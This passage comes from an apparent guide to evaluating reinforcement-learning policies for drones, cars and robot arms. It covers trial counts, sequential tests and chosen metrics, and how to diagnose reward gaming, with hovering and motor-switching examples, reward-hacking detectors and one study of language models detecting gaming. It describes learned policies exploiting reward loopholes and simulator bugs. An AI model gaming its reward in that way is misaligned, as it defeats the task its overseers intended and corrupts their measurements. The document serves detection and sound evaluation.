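| This policy lands 90% of the time | Trials of that policy |
| This reward and algorithm produce policies that land | Training runs, with several trials of each policy |
| This policy lands on pads it has never seen | Different pads |

An operator who will fly one fixed policy mainly needs trials of that policy, while a team that retrains its policy every month needs results from many training runs. If a reward leads to gaming in one training run out of five, five runs will all be free of gaming about a third of the time. Ruling out a rate that high at 95% confidence takes 14 runs without gaming.

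*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims about an algorithm, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of a simulated two-legged runner with identical settings, split into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly on a standard statistical test, even though both groups used the same algorithm.

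A few runs can agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026) trained policies with 20 seeds in each of eight simulated environments. In two of them, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three had happened to agree.

### Stop when the evidence is strong enough

Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes flights when one policy is clearly better. But an evaluator can't run an ordinary significance test after every flight and stop at the first significant result, because each additional test makes a false positive more likely. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, a method that allows a check after every trial.

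The evaluator wants to know whether a new policy is better than an old one, and gives each trial a score from 0 to 1. A running total of evidence, X, starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies it:

X ← X · (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old))

Here r_new and r_old are the two scores, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly one result changes the total. The method can adjust ξ between trials, using only the results of earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average for any choice of ξ. By Ville's inequality, the chance that X *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% error rate, the evaluator stops when X reaches 20 and concludes that the new policy is better.

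Suppose ξ stays at 0.5 and a trial scores 1 for a landing and 0 otherwise. A pair of trials multiplies X by 1.5 if only the new policy lands, halves it if only the old policy lands, and leaves it unchanged if both get the same result. If the new policy wins eight pairs and loses none, X reaches 25.6 and the test ends. With one loss, the new policy needs ten wins.

Graded scores can reduce the number of trials a test needs. A success rate counts a drone that misses the pad by a centimetre the same as one that never takes off, while a graded score might give the first 0.75 and the second 0. Graded scores also vary less. If a drone scores 1 in 80% of flights and 0 in the rest, its scores have a variance of 0.16. If it scores 0.6, 0.8 and 1 equally often, the mean is still 0.8 but the variance is about 0.027, so detecting the same gap between policies takes roughly a sixth as many trials.

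Snyder and colleagues tested this on existing records from five simulated tasks and five tasks on real robots. The graded scores gave equal credit for each of several subtasks. For success or failure, they used STEP, a sequential test from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). The table gives the total number of trials for both policies:

| | Fixed number of trials | Success or failure, with STEP | Partial credit, with N-SCORE |
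|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Testing with partial credit took 70% fewer trials than the fixed number in simulation and 43% fewer on real robots. Compared with STEP, it took 53% and 24% fewer. It settled four of the five real-robot comparisons within the limit of 50 trials per policy, while STEP settled two. Most of the advantage came from the partial-credit scores rather than from N-SCORE, since an older sequential method given the same scores needed 604 trials in simulation and 260 on real robots.

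In another of their results, from a different set of real-robot records, graded scores separated two policies in 18 trials, while a comparison based on success or failure took about 80. That overstates the advantage of graded scores, because the policies differed by about 30 points on the graded scale and 20 in success rate, which made the graded comparison easier.

Partial credit can also reward the behaviour the evaluation is meant to catch. Suppose a drone earns a quarter of a point each for reaching the pad, descending, touching down and keeping the parcel upright. A drone that always hovers over the pad averages 0.25. A drone that completes the delivery in 20% of its flights, and never reaches the pad in the others, averages 0.20. N-SCORE would correctly find that the hovering drone has the higher mean score. The evaluator should report the success rate next to any graded comparison.

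### Name the main metrics in advance

Two equally good policies will usually differ on some metric by chance. If an evaluator compares them on ten unrelated metrics, each with a 5% error rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a false difference. With 20 metrics, the chance is 64%. Related metrics, such as path length and flight time, make a false difference less likely, but a team can still find something favourable to report.

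The remedy is to write down one or two primary metrics before the first trial, along with the tolerance, the number of trials or stopping rule, and how timeouts will be treated. If there are two metrics, splitting the 5% error rate between them keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* also recommends having someone who did not write the criteria score the trials, and alternating the policies within the same session without the scorer knowing which is which.

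Choosing which seeds to report creates the same problem. *Let's Play Again* (2019) treats this selection as a case of multiple comparisons, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* criticises papers that report only their best few runs.

Comparing several policies also requires more tests. Four policies form six pairs, so splitting a 5% error rate equally leaves 0.83% for each pair, and X has to reach 120 instead of 20. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) eases this requirement by passing the error allowance from pairs already settled to those still in doubt. The method needed up to 50% fewer real-robot trials than existing rigorous methods. The evaluator has to set the initial allowances before collecting any data.

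An evaluator looking for gaming needs many metrics, but can still follow this advice by treating every unplanned finding as a lead. For example, if a policy does unexpectedly badly on parcel damage, the evaluator makes parcel damage the primary metric for a new set of flights and checks whether the result recurs.

### Choose changes that break particular shortcuts

More trials under the same conditions give a more precise estimate for those conditions only. To learn whether a policy depends on them, the evaluator keeps it fixed and changes something in its surroundings. Each change suits a different suspicion:

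| Change | A shortcut it could break |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Repeating a memorised sequence of commands |
| Disturbance, such as a gust or push | Holding a pose that is stable only when undisturbed |
| Friction | Sliding to the target instead of walking |
| Delay in sensors or motors | Cutting the motors at exactly the right moment above the pad |
| Sensor noise | Stopping a millimetre inside the tolerance |
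| A second simulator | Exploiting a bug, like the one that halts the plane in Riverraid |
| Real hardware | Relying on forces that no real motor or tyre can produce |

Changing the starting point or adding sensor noise is unlikely to expose a drone that hovers until time runs out, because it can still hover under those conditions. Changing the time limit or removing the safe option is a better test. Good performance under changed conditions shows that a behaviour is robust, which is useful to know only if the behaviour is the intended one.

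A good first change is to vary the starting states within the range that the policy met in training. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, did this with CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm attempts five tasks in a row. In training, the blocks on the table could start anywhere within a certain range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. When the researchers drew new positions from the training range, the best of three policies completed an average of 3.14 tasks instead of 4.17. Because the new positions were within that range, the researchers attribute the drop to overfitting to the test.

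Jiang and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut in a simulated task where an arm stacks one block on another. A single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so a policy may act as if every block sits on the table. When they placed the target block on top of another one, success rates fell sharply, even for policies that had scored well.

Adding noise to a policy's commands can expose movements that depend on perfect timing. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated arm had to insert a peg into a hole. With some seeds, it learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but was prone to failure on a real robot. The researchers tested each policy with random errors added to its commands and kept the one that succeeded most often. They report that success under noise correlated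 well with success on the real robot.

An average over many changes can hide which ones hurt a policy most. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 97% of standard trials and 80% of trials with some change. It succeeded in 95% of trials with changed lighting, but only 66% with a different camera position and 61% with a different starting pose for the robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes 40 trials per change to rank the changes by severity. It would require 101 trials with a particular change and 101 without it before anyone claims that the change hurts performance.

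The evaluator should also run the test procedure without changing the scene. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), which alters a scene while the robot is working, checked its software this way. Of 293 runs that should have matched the originals exactly, ten did not. The software recalculated contacts between objects even when the procedure changed nothing, and this altered the motion. Without the recalculation, all ten runs matched.

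### A J-turn that worked on one road

In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards in the same direction of travel. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a learned controller called G-Maneuver that had a reported success rate of 90.11%. The controller learns a schedule of five phases and the conditions for switching between them, rather than choosing a new command at every time step. Its developers had refined and evaluated it on dry asphalt from a single starting state.

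The new test consisted of one trial under each of 1,152 combinations of conditions in the CARLA driving simulator. It varied the weather, the time of day, the wait before the manoeuvre, how long the simulation continued afterwards, and the reversing speed and heading at which the controller switches phase. A trial counted as complete if, while the controller was active, the car turned to within 10 degrees of 180, the same tolerance as in development. To count as recoverable, the car also had to have almost stopped rotating and sliding during the last half second.

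| | Successful trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported under training conditions | | 90.11% |
| Completed under changed conditions | 215 of 1,152 | 18.7% |
| Completed and recoverable | 195 of 1,152 | 16.9% |

About 71 points of the 73-point drop appeared before the researchers applied the recoverability requirement, so they conclude that the changed conditions explain almost all of it. This is evidence of fragility rather than gaming, because the controller did perform the turn in the conditions it was developed for, and in most of the failed trials elsewhere it turned too little, which earned no credit under either criterion.

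The 16.9% also doesn't estimate how often the controller would succeed on real roads, because the grid gave every combination equal weight and varied the controller's own switching thresholds, which would normally stay at their learned values. Six of the 12 threshold combinations never passed, while the best passed in 56.2% of its trials. No trial passed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Leaving out those trials raises the best combination's pass rate to 75%.

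The weather results show how easily changing one condition can change another. The pass rate was 4.9% in fog and 22.6% in rain, although rain made the road more slippery. But the cars in the fog trials were already rolling when the manoeuvre began, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the fog or the rolling start caused the failures. Time of day and the length of the simulation after the turn should have had no effect, and they had almost none, which made them useful checks on the test itself.

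The extra criterion explains little of the overall drop, but the choice of criterion strongly affected which settings looked best. The test software's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and kept measuring after the controller had finished. The highest score, 54.2%, went to a combination of thresholds with which the car never completed the turn under control. The car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way. An algorithm that chose thresholds by this score would have picked that combination.

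Chandra Shekar and colleagues also performed two J-turns with a real car, at a low speed that the simulations had suggested was safe. Both succeeded, with turns of 179.3 and 170.7 degrees. The Wilson interval for the success rate is 34% to 100%, so the two trials are weak evidence of reliability, but they exposed a fault in the simulator. The simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real car's, yet its body leaned only about a tenth as far. A harder turn should make a car lean more, so the difference in speed can't explain both errors. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. A policy trained in this simulator could learn to depend on grip that no real tyre has, and tests in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem.

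## Decide whether a suspicious result is gaming

Suspicion usually starts when one metric improves while another gets worse. During training, a drone's return may keep climbing while its landing rate falls. When two policies are compared, the one with the smaller tracking error may use twice as much energy. Gaming produces this pattern, but so do a lack of skill, a faulty simulator or instrument, and a trade-off the designers would accept.

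### Four explanations and their tests

| Explanation | For a drone that hovers over its pad | Test result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Hovering earns more than landing | A reference policy that lands gets a lower return |
| Lack of skill | Landing earns more, but the policy hasn't learned it | A reference policy that lands gets a higher return |
| Simulator or measurement fault | The drone lands, but the log records a timeout | The pattern disappears with a second simulator or an independent instrument |
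| Legitimate trade-off | The wind is strong and the designers would rather wait | People who know the task, but not the returns, choose the hovering drone |

The reference policy can be a human pilot or a simple hand-written controller, as long as it does the task. Under the drone's original landing reward, hovering has a higher return than landing at a discount factor of 0.99, so a drone that hovers is doing what the reward encourages. At 0.95, landing has the higher return, so a drone that hovers has failed to learn to land. The two drones look identical on video, so the evaluator has to calculate both returns with the discount factor and time-limit rule used in training.

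A lower return than the reference doesn't rule out gaming, because a policy can try to exploit a loophole and do it badly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* gave a simulated four-legged robot a spurious bonus linked to high contact forces. Measured without the bonus, the robot did worse than one trained on the ordinary reward. The researchers suspect that pursuing high forces is brittle and doesn't produce a stable policy. In a case like this, the evaluator should check how much of the bonus the robot collected.

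Another way to test for a trade-off is to look for a policy that does as well on the first metric without the loss on the second. If another drone tracks its course just as closely on half the energy, accurate tracking didn't require the extra energy. Failing to find such a policy proves less, because one may be possible even if nobody has trained it yet.

Explanations can also overlap. The policy that kept its plane still in Riverraid was gaming its reward through a simulator bug, and an evaluator who found this would want to report both the gaming and the bug.

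### Plot each term of the reward

The diagnostic steps run roughly from cheap to expensive, and the first takes only the training logs. Suppose the hovering drone's reward breaks down as follows, in average points per flight without discounting:

| Training steps | Being near the pad | Landing bonus | Crash penalty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30 | 30 | −15 | 45 |
| 2 million | 60 | 40 | −5 | 95 |
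| 3 million | 480 | 2 | −0.5 | 481.5 |

The return rises at every checkpoint. Over the second million steps, all three terms improve, and the landing rate (the bonus divided by 50) rises from 60% to 80%. Over the third million, almost all of the gain in return comes from the points for being near the pad, and the landing rate drops to 4%. A plot of the return alone would show this as a sudden, large improvement.

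This step can't help with a reward with only one term, such as the mean velocity of the merging cars. It also can't show anything the reward leaves out.

### Plot held-out metrics over training

The evaluator next scores saved checkpoints on metrics not used in training and plots the scores on the same axis as the return. They then use the point where the curves separate to choose two checkpoints to compare on video.

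Checkpoints need to be fairly close together. Shihab and two co-authors found that 67% of the gaming cases in their training runs developed gradually, 24% appeared suddenly (within 10 to 20 episodes), and 9% came and went. Checkpoints saved every thousand episodes would capture the policy only before and after a sudden case, and might miss an intermittent one entirely.

Each checkpoint also needs enough episodes. With 20 flights per checkpoint, a landing rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so an apparent dip could easily be noise. If the policy learned to exploit the loophole first, the curves never separate, because the held-out metric was poor from the start.

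### Correlate the return with the task, episode by episode

For this step, the evaluator records the return and a task metric for each episode and calculates the correlation between them. The result is easy to misread. Suppose two checkpoints from the same run each make ten delivery flights in three kinds of weather:

| Weather | Earlier checkpoint: return | Earlier: intact parcels | Later checkpoint: return | Later: intact parcels |
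|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50 | 9 | 90 | 5 |
| Breeze | 40 | 8 | 80 | 4 |
| Strong wind | 30 | 7 | 70 | 3 |

Within each checkpoint, the correlation between return and the number of intact parcels across the three kinds of weather is exactly 1, because wind lowers both. But the later checkpoint's return is 40 points higher than the earlier one's, and it leaves four fewer parcels intact out of every ten. Pooling all six rows gives a correlation of −0.71.

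A high correlation within one policy mostly shows that easy episodes score well on both measures. It doesn't rule out gaming, and Pan and colleagues found positive correlations in most of their cases, including some with gaming. The evaluator should at least repeat the calculation across checkpoints under the same weather.

With 30 episodes, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.73, so the true correlation could be weak or strong. If a drone hovers on every flight, its landing rate never varies and the correlation is undefined, so there is no value to report when the gaming is most thorough.

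### Watch the highest-scoring episodes

Suppose a policy uses a loophole in 2% of 500 flights, and those flights get higher returns than all the others. A random sample of ten flights has only an 18% chance of including one that uses the loophole, whereas the ten flights with the highest returns will all use it.

Besides the top ten flights, the evaluator should watch a few random ones and those where the return and the task metric disagree most, since the top ten may just have had the easiest starts. Before learning a flight's score, the viewer should ideally write down what the drone did.

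Loopholes can also depend on where an episode starts. In the simulated arm task from *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, the researchers made one region give false reward. Random movements rarely exploited this loophole, but the learning algorithm consistently discovered it once a target fell inside the region. An evaluator who sorted the best episodes by target position would see them cluster there, but would see nothing wrong if all the test targets lay elsewhere.

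Video doesn't record motor current, contact force or anything faster than the frame rate. It can also make a policy look better than it is, as it did when the claw was between the camera and the object.

### Script the suspected exploit

By this stage the evaluator should have a specific suspicion, for example that the drone gains reward by hovering a metre above the pad. The last step is to script that behaviour and compare its return with that of a program that lands the drone as intended, as in the test with the cleaning robot.

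If the scripted exploit beats the honest program, the reward has the suspected gap. If it also comes close to the trained policy's return, the gap probably explains the policy's score. But if the script earns 100 points and the trained policy earns 480, the evaluator has misunderstood where the points come from and should go back to the plot of reward terms.

A script that earns little doesn't clear the policy either. Some exploits need timing or balance that nobody can easily write by hand.

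### A quadrotor with restless motors

In an invented case that is harder than hovering, a *quadrotor* (a drone with four rotors) has to follow a course indoors and receives 50 commands a second. In 200 simulated flights, the learned policy averages 2 centimetres from the course, while a classical controller averages 5. But at 94% of steps, the learned policy's motor commands jump between about 20% and 80% of full thrust. The reward at each step is minus the distance from the course in metres, with no other term.

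Several of the diagnostic steps reveal little here. The reward has only one term to plot. The motors' thrust alternates on every flight, so there is hardly any variation to correlate with the return. The drone looks steady on video because alternating thrust at this speed moves it up and down by only 0.3 millimetres each way. The mean change in command, plotted over training as a held-out metric, is more useful. It rises from 4 to 56 percentage points between the checkpoints where the tracking error falls from 5 centimetres to 2.

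The evaluator should first check whether the policy draws its commands at random. If the switching stops when the policy always takes its most probable command, the evaluation setup caused it. If the switching continues, the evaluator then adds the same kind of switching to the classical controller, as an alternating 30 points of thrust. The classical controller's error stays at 5 centimetres, so switching alone doesn't help. If it helps the learned policy, the timing of the switches must matter.

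Three further tests can narrow this down:

| Test | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Add motor lag to the simulator | Error stays near 2 cm | The accuracy doesn't depend on instant motors, and the switching is a cost that nobody measured |
| | Error rises sharply, but the classical controller's doesn't | The policy probably relies on motors that no real drone has |
| | Both errors rise sharply | The lag may be too severe, so the test settles little |
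| Filter the commands | Error stays near 2 cm | The switching did nothing useful, and the drone could fly with the filter |
| | Error rises | The fast changes did some of the work, or the filter's delay did the harm |
| Retrain with an effort term | Smooth commands, error near 2 cm | The old reward simply gave no reason to fly smoothly |
| | Smooth commands, error near 5 cm | Accuracy and smoothness trade off, at least in this simulator |
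| | Switching continues | The term is too weak, or training didn't find smooth control |

Real motors take time to change speed. If a motor takes 50 milliseconds to complete 63% of a change, commands that swing by 30 points each way every 20 milliseconds move the actual thrust by only about 6 points each way.

A filter that averages each command with the previous one removes the alternation almost completely, but it also delays the response by half a step, or 10 milliseconds. Delaying the commands by the same amount without averaging them shows how much of the damage comes from the delay.

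The effort term also has to be weighted heavily enough to make smooth flight the better-paid option. Suppose the term subtracts w times the mean square of the thrust commands. Alternating between 20% and 80% gives a mean square of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a steady 50%. The switching policy gains 0.03 points per step from its extra 3 centimetres of accuracy and loses 0.09w, so smooth flight earns more only if w is above a third. If the evaluator had used 0.1, switching would still have earned more, and continued switching would not have shown whether the policy could fly smoothly.

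Suppose the tests give the following results. Lag raises the learned policy's error from 2 centimetres to 31 and the classical controller's from 5 to 6. The filter raises the learned policy's error to 17 centimetres, but the delay alone raises it only to 3. Five policies retrained with w = 0.5 all fly smoothly, with errors of about 5 centimetres.

The retraining result counts as gaming a loose environment, because the policy lowered the simulated tracking error, a proxy for real tracking, in a way that probably wouldn't work on a real drone. Judging by the lag test, the 3-centimetre gain in accuracy seems to occur only in a simulator with instant motors. Without that test, the retraining would look like a legitimate trade-off, in which the designers could accept some extra motor wear for better accuracy.

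Some doubt remains because the learned policy was trained without lag, and an unfamiliar delay can disrupt a policy that isn't exploiting anything. Retraining with lag in the simulator and no effort term would be a better test. If the new policies stop switching and settle at about 5 centimetres, then switching had increased the reward because the simulated motors responded instantly.

### Detectors that compare policies

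Working through a case like this takes days, so researchers have tried to automate the first step, flagging suspicious policies. An early attempt is Polynomaly, a benchmark for detectors that Pan and colleagues built in 2022 from their traffic and pandemic simulations. Each detector gets a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable though not optimal, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward.

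The researchers ran each unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities it gave to the possible commands with those the trusted policy would have given in the same state. One of their distance measures, based on the Hellinger distance, is

D = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for a command and the sum covers all commands. It ranges from 0 to 1. If a trusted drone policy descends with probability 0.9 and holds position with probability 0.1, and a suspect has these reversed, D is 0.4.

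A detector then has to combine many distances into one score for the policy. The researchers tried the mean and the range (the largest minus the smallest). Either score can miss a difference that the other detects. If the two drones differ by 0.4 at 2% of steps and agree at the rest, the mean is only 0.008 but the range is 0.4. The range is zero if they differ by 0.4 at every step, even though the mean is then 0.4.

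Pan and colleagues measured accuracy by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. Their third detector used the mean of another distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
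| Merging traffic, weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, scope | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, concept | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, concept | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, so an evaluator who doesn't yet know what kind of gaming to expect wouldn't know which detector to use.

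The samples are also tiny. In the top row, seven problematic and three acceptable policies form 21 pairs, so 81.0% means 17 were in the right order, and one more would add almost five points. The researchers also reported each detector's highest *F-1 score*, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) with *recall* (the share of problematic policies that are flagged). All three detectors reached 0.824 on this task, the same score as flagging all ten policies.

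One author labeled each policy by comparing its true reward with the others', and the benchmark leaves out ambiguous policies. A low true reward can come from poor skill as well as gaming, so even a perfect score on the benchmark wouldn't show that a detector can tell gaming from poor skill. Distance from a trusted policy doesn't show whether a policy is better or worse, since a drone that found a safer way to land would also give different commands.

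Pan and colleagues suggest that training could use such a detector to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that this would optimise the policy against the detector. The evaluator would need a different detector afterwards.

### Detectors that flag episodes

Shihab and co-authors took a different approach in 2025, combining six detectors that examine single episodes. They ran five learning algorithms in environments that included Atari games, gridworlds and four simulated walking or running robots. The detectors look for:

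- an unusual ratio of training reward to true reward
- odd statistics in the reward signal, such as sudden jumps
- a falling correlation between training reward and true reward
- improbable sequences of three commands
- scores far outside the normal range
- interference with the code that calculates the reward

Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On these episodes, the combined detectors had a claimed precision of 78.4% and recall of 81.7%, compared with 72.4% and 67.1% for the best general-purpose anomaly detector.

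For the other 13,091 episodes, the researchers counted an episode as gaming if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and report accuracy only for the episodes with expert labels. They also chose the thresholds by cross-validation on those expert-labeled episodes, although they say they held out whole combinations of environment and algorithm for testing.

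The bigger problem for an evaluator is that the two most useful detectors need the true reward. Removing the ratio detector lowered the F-1 score from 0.800 to 0.758, and removing the correlation detector lowered it to 0.759, while removing any of the others lowered it by at most 0.013. Evaluators who can measure the true reward in every episode could plot it directly, while the rest have to rely on the four weaker detectors.

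The labels also depend on what the researchers took the task to be. For the simulated robots, they treat energy efficiency as the true objective. The standard reward for one of these robots, a two-legged runner, increases with forward speed and decreases with effort. The researchers might label a fast runner that uses a lot of energy as gaming, while the reward's designers might consider it a legitimate trade-off.

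All these figures come from the July 2025 version. The researchers revised the paper in January 2026 and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), so anyone who quotes the accuracy figures should say which version they used.

A detector's accuracy on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests how well language models detect gaming in records of other language models' work, using parts of 11 public datasets. The detectors' AUROC over all sources ranged from 0.817 to 0.962, but the four strongest were less accurate on two of the datasets than on the rest. The paper recommends reporting accuracy separately for each source, and this applies equally to robots. A detector that works on simulated runners needs new tests, with new expert labels, before anyone relies on it for drones.

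### False alarms when gaming is rare

Precision depends on how common gaming is, and 21.3% of the episodes with expert labels contained it. From that share and the published precision and recall, the detectors' false alarm rate works out at about 6.1% of honest episodes. If recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, 10,000 episodes would give:

| Share of episodes with gaming | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
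|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% (all episodes with expert labels) | 1,740 | 479 | 78% |
| 16.2% (simulated robots only) | 1,324 | 511 | 72% |
| 5% | 409 | 579 | 41% |
| 1% | 82 | 603 | 12% |

When gaming makes up 1% of cases, seven out of eight alarms are false. Shihab and co-authors estimate that a stricter threshold could raise precision to between 85% and 90% and lower recall to between 65% and 70%. At the midpoints of these ranges, precision would still be only about 21% when gaming makes up 1% of cases, and a third of the gaming would go unnoticed.

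The detectors could still help reviewers decide which episodes to watch. In the last row, reviewing the 685 flagged episodes would uncover 82 cases of gaming, compared with about seven in 685 random episodes. Gaming occurs in 0.2% of the episodes without an alarm, compared with 1% of all episodes.

Evaluators can also count alarms for each policy. If a policy games its reward in every episode, the detectors should flag about 82 of its 100 flights, compared with about six for one that never does. But a policy with an unusual, legitimate flying style may also set off false alarms on many of its flights. A count of 80 is a good reason to work through the diagnostic steps, but it shouldn't replace them.

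### What to report

The report should let a reader disagree with the verdict. It needs the two metrics that moved apart, the number of episodes and training runs behind each, the result of every test (including those that showed nothing), and recordings of a few typical flights as well as the worst ones. For the quadrotor, the main finding could read:

> In 200 simulated flights, the policy's mean tracking error was 2 cm, and the classical controller's was 5 cm. With a motor lag of 50 ms, the policy's error rose to 31 cm and the classical controller's to 6 cm. The policy's advantage probably depends on the simulator's motors responding instantly. We have not ruled out that any policy trained without lag would fail this test, and we have not flown a real drone.

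If the evidence can't separate two explanations, the evaluator should name both and say which result would decide between them, so the team knows which experiment to run next. The evaluator can leave the verdict at "suspicious" if the report states what would change it.

The recommendation should match the cause. If a policy that does the task as intended gets less reward than the exploit, the team has to change the reward. If the reward is sound but the success criterion or an instrument is wrong, the team should correct the metric and any earlier results that used it. The quadrotor's problem is in the environment, so the team should model the motors realistically in the simulator before changing the reward.

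Any of these repairs creates a new training problem, possibly with a new loophole, so the team should retrain with several seeds and repeat the evaluation with a fresh held-out metric. For the quadrotor, that could be motor temperature after a real flight.
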